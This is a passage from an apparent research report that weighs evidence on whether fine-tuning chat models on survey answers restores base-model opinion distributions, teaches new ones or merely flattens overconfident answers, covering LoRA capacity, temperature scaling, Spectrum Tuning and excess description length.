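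A table of 70,000 opinion distributions, each giving one group's answers to one question, takes 700,000 bits at ten bits per distribution. Ten bits are enough to record each answer's share to within a few percentage points, because they can distinguish 1,024 possibilities and there are 969 ways to divide 100% among four answers in steps of 1/16. If the correction can store one bit per number, it can hold six copies of the table. Recording the shares to the nearest percentage point would take about 17.4 bits per distribution, or 1.2 million bits in total, which still fits.

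One bit per number is an assumption, and training may store less than that, but the coarse table needs only a sixth of a bit per number. Real opinion tables can also be compressed, because people in neighbouring countries often answer alike and a group that is conservative on one question tends to be conservative on others. The low rank of a correction is therefore no evidence that it restored anything.

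A low-rank correction's capacity to store the survey table is not evidence that it learned the table. The chat model has thousands of times more capacity, and that doesn't show that it contains any particular survey. Capacity is more useful for ruling storage out. A rank-1 correction to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers, which at 16 bits each hold at most 131,072 bits, less than a fifth of the coarse table. If a correction that small reproduced all 70,000 distributions, much of the information would have to come from the model, unless the table could be compressed more than fivefold. An experimenter who wants low rank to count as evidence should therefore use a much smaller correction than usual, and first compress the survey data to find out how much information it contains.

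### New directions in the weights

Another argument for new learning rests on intruder dimensions, the prominent new directions that LoRA adds to the weights. Any matrix can be broken down into singular vectors, the separate directions in which it acts, each with a singular value that measures how strongly it acts there. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compared the ten strongest directions in each fine-tuned matrix with every direction in the original, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The paper counted a direction as an intruder if its similarity to every original direction was below a threshold.

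In Llama-2-7B, trained on mathematics or code, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256. Ordinary fine-tuning produced almost none, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. The mathematics model had no intruders at rank 2,048 either, which suggests that they result from restricting the update to few dimensions. The pattern also appeared in RoBERTa, a much smaller model, on six classification tasks where LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning were about equally accurate. The number of intruders rose with the amount of training data and then levelled off, as one might expect if the update stored new material in new directions.

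However, the measurement can't establish that an "intruder" direction is as new as the name suggests. The singular vectors of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix span the whole space, so every direction is a mixture of them. A direction that mixed all 4,096 in equal parts would have a similarity of only 1/64 to each and would count as an intruder at almost any threshold. It could still be a combination that the original model used weakly. This possibility is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that LoRA amplified directions already present in GPT-3.

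A more serious problem for the argument is that the intruder directions don't seem to contain much of what the model learned. Shrinking their singular values improved the models' predictions of pretraining text and barely reduced accuracy on the fine-tuning task. If these directions had stored the new knowledge, shrinking them should have hurt performance on that task most.

Comparisons of how much LoRA and full fine-tuning learn and forget are no more decisive. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA lost less of a model's earlier ability when they trained it on mathematics and code, but could fall short of full fine-tuning on code. The newer study also found that LoRA forgot less when models had learned the task equally well, though some learning rates and scaling settings made it forget more. In a chat model, LoRA may preserve the narrow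 answers along with the abilities, so less forgetting is not a sign of return to the base model.

None of these experiments involved opinions, and the two main models had not been post-trained as assistants. A better test would use a base model, its chat version and a fine-tune of the chat version on survey answers. Subtracting the chat model's weights from the base model's gives the change that would completely undo post-training. If the fine-tune's change to the weights is largely in the same direction, it is reversing post-training. If it isn't, the case that the fine-tune teaches something new is only slightly stronger, because different changes to the weights can produce the same answers.

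### What a fine-tune on survey answers learned

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, because the study fine-tuned a base model and its chat version on the same opinion data. It used LoRA to train seven models on World Values Survey answers. Each prompt named a country, asked how someone from there would answer a question and listed the options. Training reduced the KL divergence from that country's real answers to the probabilities the model gave the option letters. Fine-tuning on SubPOP, a set of American survey answers, has also produced gains over prompting.

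The training set had 6,841 distributions, covering 150 questions in 46 countries. For testing, the researchers set aside African countries, a group of medium-income countries and a later block of questions. They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over the test sets of each kind.

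| Llama-3-8B | New questions | Training questions in new countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Base model, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Chat model | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Chat model, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The fine-tuned chat model did far better than the base model on the training questions, even though the countries were new to it, which is good evidence that it learned something new. Further tests suggest that it mostly learned how people in general answer each question. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one, the fine-tuned chat model's average over all the test sets fell from 0.823 to 0.786. The average was 0.613 before fine-tuning, so about four-fifths of the gain remained with the wrong country. Across the seven models, the average fall was only 0.026 according to their results table, although their text gives a much larger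 figure, 16.7%.

At the ten bits per distribution used above, typical answers to 150 questions would take only 1,500 bits to store. The fine-tuned chat model also seems to have learned something about the layout of the questions, since shuffling the answer options made it worse by 0.06 to 0.08 on the training questions but by only about 0.02 on new ones. This is what one would expect if the model had partly memorised which letter was popular for each question, though Cao and colleagues consider the effect small.

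The final scores also suggest that the data mattered more than the starting point. The seven models' averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.77 before fine-tuning and from 0.80 to 0.83 afterwards. Models built on Llama 2 and Qwen ended up at about the same level as the Llama-3 models, despite different pretraining. A return to the same pretrained opinions could explain why Llama-3's base and chat versions converged, but not why the whole group did.

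The results on new questions, where a stored table is no help, favour the view that the fine-tune restores a lost range of opinions. The same training data raised the base model's score by only 0.015 but raised the chat model's by almost 0.20, to slightly above where the base model had started. If the survey data had taught general lessons about public opinion, the base model should have benefited too. Most of the chat model's gain on new questions therefore seems to come from reversing an effect of post-training. The chat version of Llama-3 also improved from about 0.61 to 0.76 on a separate Pew survey that contributed nothing to the training set.

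So the same fine-tune appears to have taught the model new answers to the questions it trained on and, on the other questions, undone some of the damage from post-training. But the scores measure how close a model's answers are to people's, and two models can be equally close while giving different answers. On the new questions, the chat model may have recovered the base model's opinions, or it may only have stopped putting nearly all its probability on one option.

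## A third explanation: flatter answers, and how to check where the model ends up

The third explanation for the wider range is that post-training made the model overconfident, and training on varied answers made it less so. When a chat model stops putting nearly all its probability on one option, its answers usually move closer to those of any population whose members disagree with each other, whether or not the model has learned or recovered anything about that population.

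The fine-tune may also have taught the model the answer format. A chat model that used to respond with a paragraph about the complexity of the issue learns to reply with one of the listed options, and its score improves without any change in its opinions. Models often learn format first, which also affects curves of how much they learn per example.

Cao and colleagues' results on new questions fit this explanation as well as they fit restoration. The survey data may have helped the base model so little because the model had little overconfidence to correct.

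### Dividing the log-odds or subtracting a tilt

The simplest way to flatten a distribution is to raise the sampling temperature, T. This turns each answer's probability pᵢ into

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Flattening divides the log-odds between any two answers by the temperature T, while restoration, in its simplest form, subtracts a tilt from them. On the two questions from the case for restoration, subtracting the tilt brought 98.8% and 95.9% "agree" back to the base model's 60% and 30%. A temperature of 4 gives 75% and 69%. No temperature can bring either figure below 50%, so flattening can't bring back a majority that post-training reversed.

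If post-training only sharpened the base model, raising all its probabilities to the same power and rescaling them, then flattening the chat model's answers with the right temperature would restore the base model's probabilities exactly. The evidence suggests that post-training does more. Binz and colleagues found that it changed which answers were most probable. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared base and chat models' choices of random numbers, and in all 15 usable pairs the chat model's choices were less uniform. Chat models also tended to share favourites. Asked for a number from 1 to 5, they chose 3 most often in 30 of 33 combinations of model and test condition, and from 1 to 10 they chose 7 most often in 28 of 33. The paper's title describes instruction tuning as installing such habits as well as sharpening them, and changing the temperature could reverse only the sharpening.

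### How far training on random choices spreads

If flattening is a general skill, a model should be able to learn it from data that contains no opinions. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) provided the first substantial evidence that it can. The researchers trained rank-4 LoRA corrections, less than 0.1% of each model's parameters, for three chat models (Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B) in at most 50 steps. The training target was a full distribution over valid answers instead of one correct answer.

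Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 chose 5 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised the entropy of its choices from 1.5 to 3.3 bits, almost exactly the maximum for ten numbers. For first names, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a sample of 200 from American birth records. It then produced 490 different names in 1,000 attempts, up from 129, and most of the names it gave were not in the sample. Those names must have come from pretraining, so a small fine-tune can bring more of a model's existing knowledge into its answers.

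They then trained on five kinds of task and tested on a sixth. The tasks covered names, African countries and similar lists, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations. Entropy rose on the omitted task for all three models, although models did noticeably better on countries and fruits when training had included them. The effect also extended to invented biographies, which resembled none of the six tasks. Of 1,000 biographies by Llama-2, 284 were about someone called Evelyn before the training and 11 were afterwards.

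The biographies also provide a rough check on whether the model only became flatter. The original Llama-2 made 966 of its subjects female, 13 male and 17 non-binary. After training, the figures were 762, 189 and 31. A temperature of about 3.1 would explain why the odds of female to male fell from 74 to 1 to 4 to 1. But it would also have reduced the odds of female to non-binary from 57 to 1 to about 4 to 1, and they fell only to 25 to 1. No single temperature explains both changes, and the new split looks more like a real population than a flattened version of the old one. This may be the result of new learning, though, because each biography starts with a name and the training names came from real births, so more male names could have produced more male subjects.

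Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, took the idea further by training only on numbers. They prompted models for one random number from a named distribution with stated parameters, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. They trained on 1,988 such prompts from 24 families of distribution and kept 12 other families for testing. The 12 models, most of them chat models, had 0.6 to 27 billion parameters and were fine-tuned using LoRA at rank 16. One version of the training used the target probability of every possible next token, and the other used numbers drawn from the target distribution.

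On the new families, both versions of the training typically reduced the Wasserstein distance from the target by a factor of two to four. Answers to requests in ordinary language also became more varied. The researchers made 102 requests for random cities, animals, foods and so on, and counted how many first tokens it took to cover 90% of the model's probability. For Gemma-3-27B, the first version raised the average from 2.3 to 63, and the share of distinct answers among 100 rose from 6% to 40%. The training data contained no cities or animals, so the model can't have learned those from it.

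The share of distinct answers rose in 8 of the 12 models but fell in two Llama models and the smallest Qwen. On NoveltyBench, which scores answers on both variety and quality, 8 models improved, but GPT-OSS-20B scored much worse (2.2 against 3.8) even though its answers were more varied. Most models also got somewhat worse at arithmetic.

Baldelli and colleagues tested whether raising the temperature could have the same effect as fine-tuning. They sampled the original models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5, and by temperature 3 none produced a valid number more than 30% of the time. They then chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, which unfairly favored the original models, but the fine-tuned models still did better in 10 of 12 cases. For Qwen3-14B, the distance from the target was 0.246 originally, 0.133 with the best temperature for each prompt, and about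 0.1 after fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can do more than flatten answers, but the task made that easier because each prompt stated the shape of the distribution. The model could learn to follow instructions about shape, which a survey question doesn't contain. Temperature is also a stronger alternative on surveys than on free generation, because a researcher can apply it to the four answer options alone, where it can't produce invalid output.

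Baldelli and colleagues offer a second argument against flattening. Most models predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, which would be surprising if training had evened out probabilities across the whole vocabulary. This rules out crude flattening but not a correction of overconfidence, since an overconfident model also predicts text better once its probabilities are less extreme.

What a model learns from fine-tuning seems to depend on the training data. Baldelli and colleagues reran the 2024 recipe on four newer models. It improved three of them on their benchmark but left a far larger error than their own method did, despite about seven times as many training steps. They suggest that this is because the target sets in the earlier study's released data were all uniform. Training on uniform targets teaches a model to spread its answers evenly, but not when one answer should be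 more common than another. Survey data does contain that information, but a model may first learn to spread its answers evenly because that is easier.

Near-uniform answers seem to be easy to produce. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, searched for prompts that make a model output a given next-token distribution, and found that very low and very high entropies were easier to reach than moderate ones. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) reports that adding one newly coined word for diversity to the prompt made a model's guesses in a number game much more varied. A rise in entropy is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tune did more than flatten the model's answers. But Wang and colleagues also found that distributions produced by language models, even models other than the one being prompted, were easier to reach than random targets. If this holds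 for fine-tuning, a base model's distribution may be easier to restore than an arbitrary new one is to teach.

Neither fine-tuning study measured opinions or compared the fine-tuned model with its pretrained version. The studies show that a small fine-tune on unrelated data can widen a chat model's answers on many subjects, but not whether the wider distribution matches the pretrained model's.

### Comparing four distributions on each question

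The most direct test is to compare the fine-tuned model's answers to each question with those of the base model, the survey used for fine-tuning, and the chat model flattened by a single temperature. Here is an invented example with four answers.

| Distribution | Answer probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Total variation from fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | .38, .31, .20, .11 | 1.87 | 0 |
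| Base model | .40, .30, .20, .10 | 1.85 | .02 |
| Target survey | .25, .25, .30, .20 | 1.99 | .19 |
| Chat model | .94, .04, .01, .01 | 0.40 | .56 |
| Chat model at temperature 4 | .48, .22, .15, .15 | 1.82 | .14 |

The flattened chat model, the base model and the fine-tuned model have almost the same entropy. But the fine-tuned model's total variation distance is .02 from the base model and .14 from the flattened chat model, so restoration is the best explanation on this question. The fine-tuned model is also .19 from the survey, which counts against new learning.

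Flattening should be tested at the temperature that brings the chat model's answers closest to the fine-tuned model's. For this question, that temperature is nearly 7, which reduces the distance between them from .14 to about .08. The distance can't go much lower because the fine-tuned model gives one of the last two answers nearly twice the probability of the other, while the chat model gives them equal probability at any temperature.

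This obstacle disappears when a question has only two answers. Changing the temperature can turn 95% into any figure between 50% and 100%, so a temperature chosen separately for each question could match any fine-tuned model that kept the same majorities. The researcher should therefore choose one temperature for the whole survey, ideally using questions that are not in the test. The temperature of 1.5 that Grief-Albert and colleagues tried is low compared with those needed here.

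Questions on which the base model and the survey agree can't show whether fine-tuning restored a lost range of opinions or taught a new one, and questions on which they nearly agree are little better. If the base model and the survey are .03 apart, for example, the fine-tuned model can be at most .03 closer to one than to the other.

Sampling error would hide this difference. If a researcher estimates the fine-tuned model's distribution from 100 answers, the estimate will be about .07 from the true distribution on average. With 1,000 answers, the error falls to about .02. Reading the letter probabilities directly avoids sampling error but introduces the biases that come with letters.

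The same reasoning applies to the flattened chat model, which in the example is .13 from the base model. A good test therefore uses questions on which all three reference distributions are far apart. The researcher should choose them before looking at the fine-tuned model. Averaging over many unselected questions would dilute the result, because uninformative questions add the same amount to each distance.

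The fine-tuned model could also end up between the base model and the survey. A model halfway between them would give .325, .275, .25 and .15, which is .10 from each. This could mean that the fine-tune partly restored the old distribution and partly taught the new one, so the results should include every distance, not just the nearest match. A fine-tune might also flatten the chat model's answers by mixing them with a uniform guess, which preserves their order just as raising the temperature does. A useful control would be to train a second copy of the chat model on the same questions with equal probabilities as the target. If it gained as much as the copy trained on real answers, the content of the survey would not have mattered.

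### Spectrum Tuning

The largest relevant experiment is in *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which uses a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, all with many acceptable answers. Some tasks record how different people answered the same survey questions, voted in the same online consultations or rated the same films. Others are lists of interchangeable texts (haikus, baby names), draws from random distributions, or problems that call for reasoning under uncertainty. The training portion had about 38,800 sequences, including 3,000 from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey answers. The test tasks came from separate sources, including the World Values Survey.

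Each training sequence starts with a description of the task, followed by a series of examples in random order. In a survey task, these might be one person's answers to a series of questions. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a task and shuffle its examples.
2. Put them in one sequence after the description, leaving the description out 20% of the time.
3. Train the model to predict each answer from everything before it, ignoring its predictions of the description and the questions. If there is no description, ignore the first answer too.
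4. Go through the data only once.

If z is the description, xₖ is the k-th question and yₖ is its answer, training minimises

−Σₖ log p(yₖ | z, x₁, y₁, …, xₖ₋₁, yₖ₋₁, xₖ)

For the first answer, the model has only the description and the question, so the best it can do is match how often each answer occurs. For later answers, it has to infer from the earlier ones what kind of person or process it is predicting. Training on the data only once makes it harder to memorise individual answers.

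Sorensen and colleagues trained base versions of three models and compared them with the original base and chat versions. The first three columns of results below measure how well each model predicts individuals' answers to the World Values Survey from 1 to 21 of each person's other answers. Loss is the average of −log p, in nats, where p is the probability the model assigned to the answer the person gave. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answers and those of whole countries on a separate set of international survey questions.

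| Model | Version | Loss | Accuracy | Calibration error | Divergence from countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Base | 1.50 | 42.1% | 0.015 | 0.094 |
| | Chat | 4.10 | 40.4% | 0.223 | 0.270 |
| | Tuned | 1.36 | 42.6% | 0.006 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.74 | 41.1% | 0.020 | 0.088 |
| | Chat | 4.35 | 40.6% | 0.191 | 0.274 |
| | Tuned | 1.48 | 44.3% | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 1.57 | 41.6% | 0.012 | 0.108 |
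| | Chat | 1.76 | 39.4% | 0.024 | 0.163 |
| | Tuned | 1.42 | 41.7% | 0.005 | 0.091 |

Gemma's three versions are within about two percentage points of one another in accuracy, but the chat model's loss is far higher. Accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first, while loss depends on the probability it gives the person's real answer. The base model's loss of 1.50 means it typically gave that answer a probability of 22%. The chat model typically gave it 1.7%, and the tuned model 26%.

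A large gap in loss with a small gap in accuracy suggests that the chat model's first choices are still about as good as the base model's, but that it is much too confident in them. If it gives its first choice a probability of 98% and is right 40% of the time, a loss of 4.10 implies that when it's wrong, it typically gives the real answer a probability of about one in a thousand. Flattening could repair this, since a higher temperature would reduce the loss without changing the accuracy. Accuracy doesn't show whether the model still ranks the less likely answers well.

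Across 76 comparisons of base and chat models on other tasks, each with a fixed set of answers, accuracy fell significantly after post-training in 35 and rose in 7. Changing the temperature can't recover any of that loss, because it never changes which answer is most likely. The study also sampled the models at eight temperatures from 0.5 to 10 on tasks such as listing valid items. In eight of nine settings, the tuned model produced more distinct valid answers at its best temperature than the base or chat model did at theirs. But the study didn't run this temperature test on the survey questions, where it would have been most useful for this report.

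Some of the tuned models' advantage over the base models comes from learning the format. When given only a description, the base models put about half of their probability on text that wasn't a valid answer, while the tuned models put more than 90% on valid answers. To measure this effect, Sorensen and colleagues trained the base models on 3,900 sequences of ordinary test questions with one correct answer, in the same format. With the fully tuned models' average loss on multiple-choice tasks set to 1.00, the base models' loss was 1.19 before this training and 1.03 after it. So data with no range of opinion produced more than four-fifths of the improvement in loss.

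Format does not explain the better match with whole distributions, because that measure rescales the probabilities of the valid answers to add up to one before comparing them. Averaged over seven datasets and three models, the divergence was 0.083 for the base models and 0.069 for the fully tuned ones. Training on questions with one correct answer made it worse, at 0.111. Training on the same number of sequences from the varied data gave 0.086, no better than the base models. Improving on pretraining therefore required both the right kind of data and a lot of it, which suggests that the full training taught the models something new about how answers are distributed.

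The tuning started from base weights, so these results show improvements to a base model, not repairs to a chat model. The tuned models are poor assistants. On an instruction-following test, the tuned Gemma scored 0.41 and the chat version scored 0.81. The tuning is also more extensive than the small fine-tunes used elsewhere in this debate, because it uses a large training set and appears to update all of a model's weights.

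One variation did start from chat weights. Before training, the chat models had an average divergence of 0.228, and afterwards they had 0.069, the same as the models trained from base weights. The data can therefore repair a chat model by this measure, and since the result is better than the base models' 0.083, a plain return to the base distribution can't be the whole story. But a chat model that became much flatter and then learned a little from the data could produce the same score, as could one that first recovered the base model's answers. (A fine-tune can also raise diversity by imitating its examples while changing what the answers contain.)

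The missing measurement is the distance from each repaired chat model to its own base version and to a flattened copy of the original chat model. Sorensen and colleagues have released their code, and each of their main training runs took 16 to 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, a common type of data-centre chip. Repeating the chat-weight runs and making the four-way comparison would therefore take fairly little effort and compute.

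## Whether the chat model needs fewer examples

Two chat models can end up giving the same answers after very different amounts of training, so how quickly a model learns is separate evidence from its final answers. People usually relearn a language they once spoke faster than they first learned it, because they still remember some of it. Similarly, if post-training suppressed a chat model's range of opinions without erasing it, a few examples should be enough to bring it back. A distribution of opinions that the model never had should take more examples, because the training data has to supply all the information.

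"Fast" only means something in comparison, and the obvious comparison is with the chat model's own base version, fine-tuned on the same opinion data. A researcher tracks both models' loss on people's answers, measured here in bits. Suppose the base model starts at 2.0 bits per answer, the chat model starts at 5.0, and both reach 1.8 with enough training. The explanations predict different curves:

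- If the fine-tune restores the base model's opinions, the chat model falls to 2.0 bits within a few examples. From there the two curves run together, because both models have the same distribution and the same things left to learn.
- If the fine-tune teaches a new distribution, both models need many examples to get below 2.0 bits. If post-training also erased the base model's opinions, the chat model needs many examples even to reach 2.0.
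- If the fine-tune flattens the chat model's answers, the loss falls quickly to whatever a flattened chat model would score, which may be very close to 2.0.

A slow first drop would therefore be evidence against restoration, but a fast one would fit both restoration and flattening equally well. One fine-tune could also do more than one of these things, as Cao and colleagues' fine-tune seems to have done, but final scores like theirs don't show how many examples each one took.

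### Counting the bits a model learns

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn a learning curve into a single number called excess description length (EDL). It estimates how many bits of information a model has absorbed from its training data that also help it predict new data. The calculation has four steps:

1. Before training on each example, record the model's loss on the answer. Then update the model and go on to the next example.
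2. Add up these losses over the first pass through all n examples.
3. Finish training, with more passes if they help, and measure the final model's average loss on test examples from the same source.
4. Subtract n times this test loss from the sum.

In symbols,

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

where ℓ is the loss, θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on question xᵢ and answer yᵢ, and θ* is the final model.

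The sum of the losses in step 2 is also the number of bits a sender would use to transmit the answers to a receiver who has an identical copy of the model, the same questions and the same training recipe. The sender encodes each answer using the model's current probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on it before the next one. Some of the bits carry general information about how people answer, which the model learns. Step 4 subtracts the rest, which encode the unpredictable part of each answer and would add just as much to the final model's loss on new data.

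Here is an invented run with eight answers.

| Model | Loss before each update (bits) | Sum | 8 × final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0, 1.9, 1.9, 1.8, 1.9, 1.8, 1.8, 1.9 | 15.0 | 14.4 | 0.6 |
| Chat | 5.0, 3.2, 2.3, 2.0, 1.9, 1.9, 1.8, 1.9 | 20.0 | 14.4 | 5.6 |

The chat model's loss had further to fall, so its higher EDL is not a sign of new learning. The timing of the extra bits is better evidence, and 4.7 of the 5 bits separating the two models come from the first three answers. If the fine-tune restored the base model's opinions through one simple correction, the difference would stay near 5 bits as the training set grew. If the chat model had to learn each question's answers again, the difference would keep growing as new questions were added.

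Real losses are much noisier than these. Even a model that perfectly predicts shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% has a loss between 1.3 and 3.3 bits on each answer, depending on which one the person gave. Over 1,000 answers, the total loss has a standard deviation of about 19 bits, far more than the difference in the example. Giving both models the same answers in the same order, as Donoway and colleagues advise for comparisons, cancels much of the noise. Training on each question's full distribution of answers, as Cao and colleagues did, removes the noise from individual respondents.

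EDL is hard to interpret without the final test loss, because a lower EDL can mean that a model needed less information or that it learned less well. If the chat model in the table had overfitted and finished with a test loss of 2.0 bits, its EDL would have been 4.0 instead of 5.6. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average, provided that no update makes the expected loss on new data worse. Training on small survey datasets can easily break this condition, because repeated passes over them lead to overfitting.

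An older measure, surplus description length, avoids this problem by subtracting the best achievable loss instead of the final model's loss. Donoway and colleagues replaced it because the best achievable loss is usually unknown, but for opinion data a large survey gives a good estimate. A model predicting strangers' answers can't achieve an average loss below the entropy of the real answer shares, so a researcher could subtract that entropy from both models' losses to compare them against the same baseline.

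### Why the bits per example rise or fall

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified learners to show what makes EDL large or small. They offer these learners as illustrations, not as accurate descriptions of neural networks.

One of them learns from random labels. With four equally likely answers, each answer takes 2 bits to encode both before and after training, because memorising the training answers doesn't help predict new ones. The EDL is therefore zero. But this result requires a model that starts out well calibrated, and chat models are often poorly calibrated. In the invented question about trust in government, the chat model gave the four answers probabilities of 5, 85, 5 and 5%, so random answers would take an average of 3.3 bits each to encode. Training could reduce this to 2 bits by flattening the model's distribution, which would produce a positive EDL on data that contains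 no opinions. Random answers are therefore a useful control for opinion research, because they show how much of a chat model's EDL flattening alone can produce.

A single example can be decisive. Suppose a model gives equal weight to eight possible rules, only one of which predicts "yes" on a certain question. The model gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, so if the answer is "yes", the example gives the model 3 bits of information and eliminates the other seven rules. Donoway and colleagues suggest that elicitation works this way, so a model that already contains a few ways of responding to a task may need only one example to pick out the right one.

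The example has to be surprising, however. If the answer is "no", which happens seven times out of eight under the model's own beliefs, it eliminates one rule and supplies only 0.19 bits. The average over both answers is 0.54 bits. The paper claims that a label can provide as much information about the rule as there is uncertainty about the rule, even when the label has little entropy. This is wrong as a claim about averages, because the mutual information between two quantities can't exceed the entropy of either.

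Decisive examples are also rare for opinions, because one person's answer seldom rules out a whole distribution. Suppose a model has to choose between the chat model's distribution on the trust question and the base model's 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and the survey matches the base model. Each survey answer provides an average of 1.25 bits of evidence, the KL divergence between the two, so about four answers produce odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the base model's distribution. Reaching the same odds against a flat 25% for each option takes about 28 answers, since each provides only 0.15 bits. A model could therefore learn that its old answers were too concentrated long before it learned which options were more popular, so flattening best fits the earliest part of the learning curve.

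For skills with many components, Donoway and colleagues use the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect a full set of coupons. Suppose a task contains K separate concepts, and seeing one example of a concept reduces the loss on it by Δ bits. After n examples, the average EDL per example is

(KΔ/n) [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

EDL per example rises at first, peaks at about 0.3Δ when there are 1.79 examples per concept, and then falls as more and more examples repeat concepts the model has already learned. With 100 concepts, the peak comes at about 179 examples, when the model has seen 83% of the concepts. With a single concept, EDL per example falls almost from the start. Donoway and colleagues take an initial rise as a sign of teaching and a steady fall as a sign of elicitation.

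Applied to opinions, this method can show how many separate changes a fine-tune has to make. If post-training shifted every topic in the same way, the fine-tune has one shift to correct, and the chat model's EDL per example should fall from the beginning. If post-training shifted 100 topics in different ways, the curve should rise first. The number of changes is related to whether the fine-tune restored old opinions or taught new ones, but it doesn't settle the question. Recovering 100 suppressed distributions one at a time would produce the initial rise expected from teaching, while learning one simple new rule, such as always favouring the most cautious option, would produce the immediate fall expected from eliciting an existing ability.

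Coverage of the test set also matters, because a rule that saves Δ bits per answer on a share π of the questions lowers the average loss by only πΔ. If immigration made up 5% of the test and a fine-tune fully restored opinions on it, saving 1 bit per answer, the average loss would fall by 0.05 bits. It is therefore worth calculating the curves for each topic as well as for the whole survey.

Many tasks require a model to learn both a format and a capability. Models tend to learn the format within a few examples, which produces an early burst of EDL, while the capability takes longer. In opinion research, the base model needs to learn the format at least as much as the chat model does. Base models can put about half of their probability on invalid text, as Sorensen and colleagues' did, which adds about 1 bit to the loss on every answer. A chat model that reliably replies with one of the options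 could therefore have a lower loss than the base model started with just because it avoids invalid text, and appear to have gone beyond what pretraining taught.

### Experiments on skills and facts

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026), the companion study to Donoway and colleagues' framework, measured EDL on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. When a model already had the capability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of its best performance. When the model lacked the capability, teaching it to a similar level took orders of magnitude more information.

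The most convincing evidence in this work comes from an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues trained models on a skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with the usual operator symbols. The models included versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion. The researchers report that this training turned a task the model would otherwise have had to learn into one it only had to access. The information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the shape of the EDL curve changed accordingly. Since the researchers had added the skill themselves, this is good evidence that earlier learning can speed up later learning. When they randomly shuffled the labels, EDL fell almost to zero.

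As a second signature, they report that a low-rank correction (LoRA) does worse than ordinary fine-tuning once EDL passes a certain number of bits per trainable parameter, roughly 0.01 to 0.1 for elicitation and more than 1 for teaching. The cause of these thresholds is an open question, and an opinion fine-tune might never come near them. A correction with 4.2 million parameters would reach the lowest threshold at an EDL of 42,000 bits. If a fine-tune on survey answers had an EDL of 500 bits, the correction would reach that threshold only if it had 50,000 parameters or fewer.

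Training fewer parameters also makes the test more demanding. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, an earlier study by the same group (NeurIPS 2025), fine-tuned only a randomly chosen subset of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. Across tasks, model families and model sizes, the share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters increased.

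*Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize*, a summary of other researchers' work, gives a maximum of about 3.6 memorised bits per parameter. The figure comes from training whole models, so it is only a rough guide to how much a few trained parameters could store. It implies that 100 parameters could hold 360 bits, enough for 36 opinion distributions at ten bits each. So if training 100 parameters took a chat model halfway back to its base model's answers on 1,000 questions, the parameters could not have stored those answers. They could still have flattened the chat model's distributions, since that takes only one number. But 10,000 parameters could hold 3,600 distributions, so a fine-tune of that size could have stored the answers.

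The number of examples can also be misleading because some examples contain far more information than others. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were enough to bring out substantial reasoning ability in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. A worked solution can run to thousands of words, whereas an answer to a four-option question contains at most 2 bits of information. The same 29 solutions did little for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions, or made them worse, even though their validation loss fell. So a small dataset may work only if the model already has a suitable ability, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee that it does. This is a reason to measure the distribution of opinions directly as the loss falls.

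Fine-tuning on a single dataset can first elicit what a model already has and later teach it something new. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes a method that trains a model without correct labels. It uses the model's own predictions as worked examples for the next round and requires the predictions to be logically consistent. With about 2,000 examples, repeated fine-tuning recovered 91 to 99% of the improvement that correct labels would have produced. With about 30,000, it fell further behind training on correct labels, and the post suggests that the larger runs with correct labels were teaching the model something new. The post used only tasks with objectively right answers, but its finding is a reason not to classify an opinion fine-tune by its final result, because the first few hundred answers might restore or flatten the model's range of opinions and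 the remaining thousands might teach it a new one.

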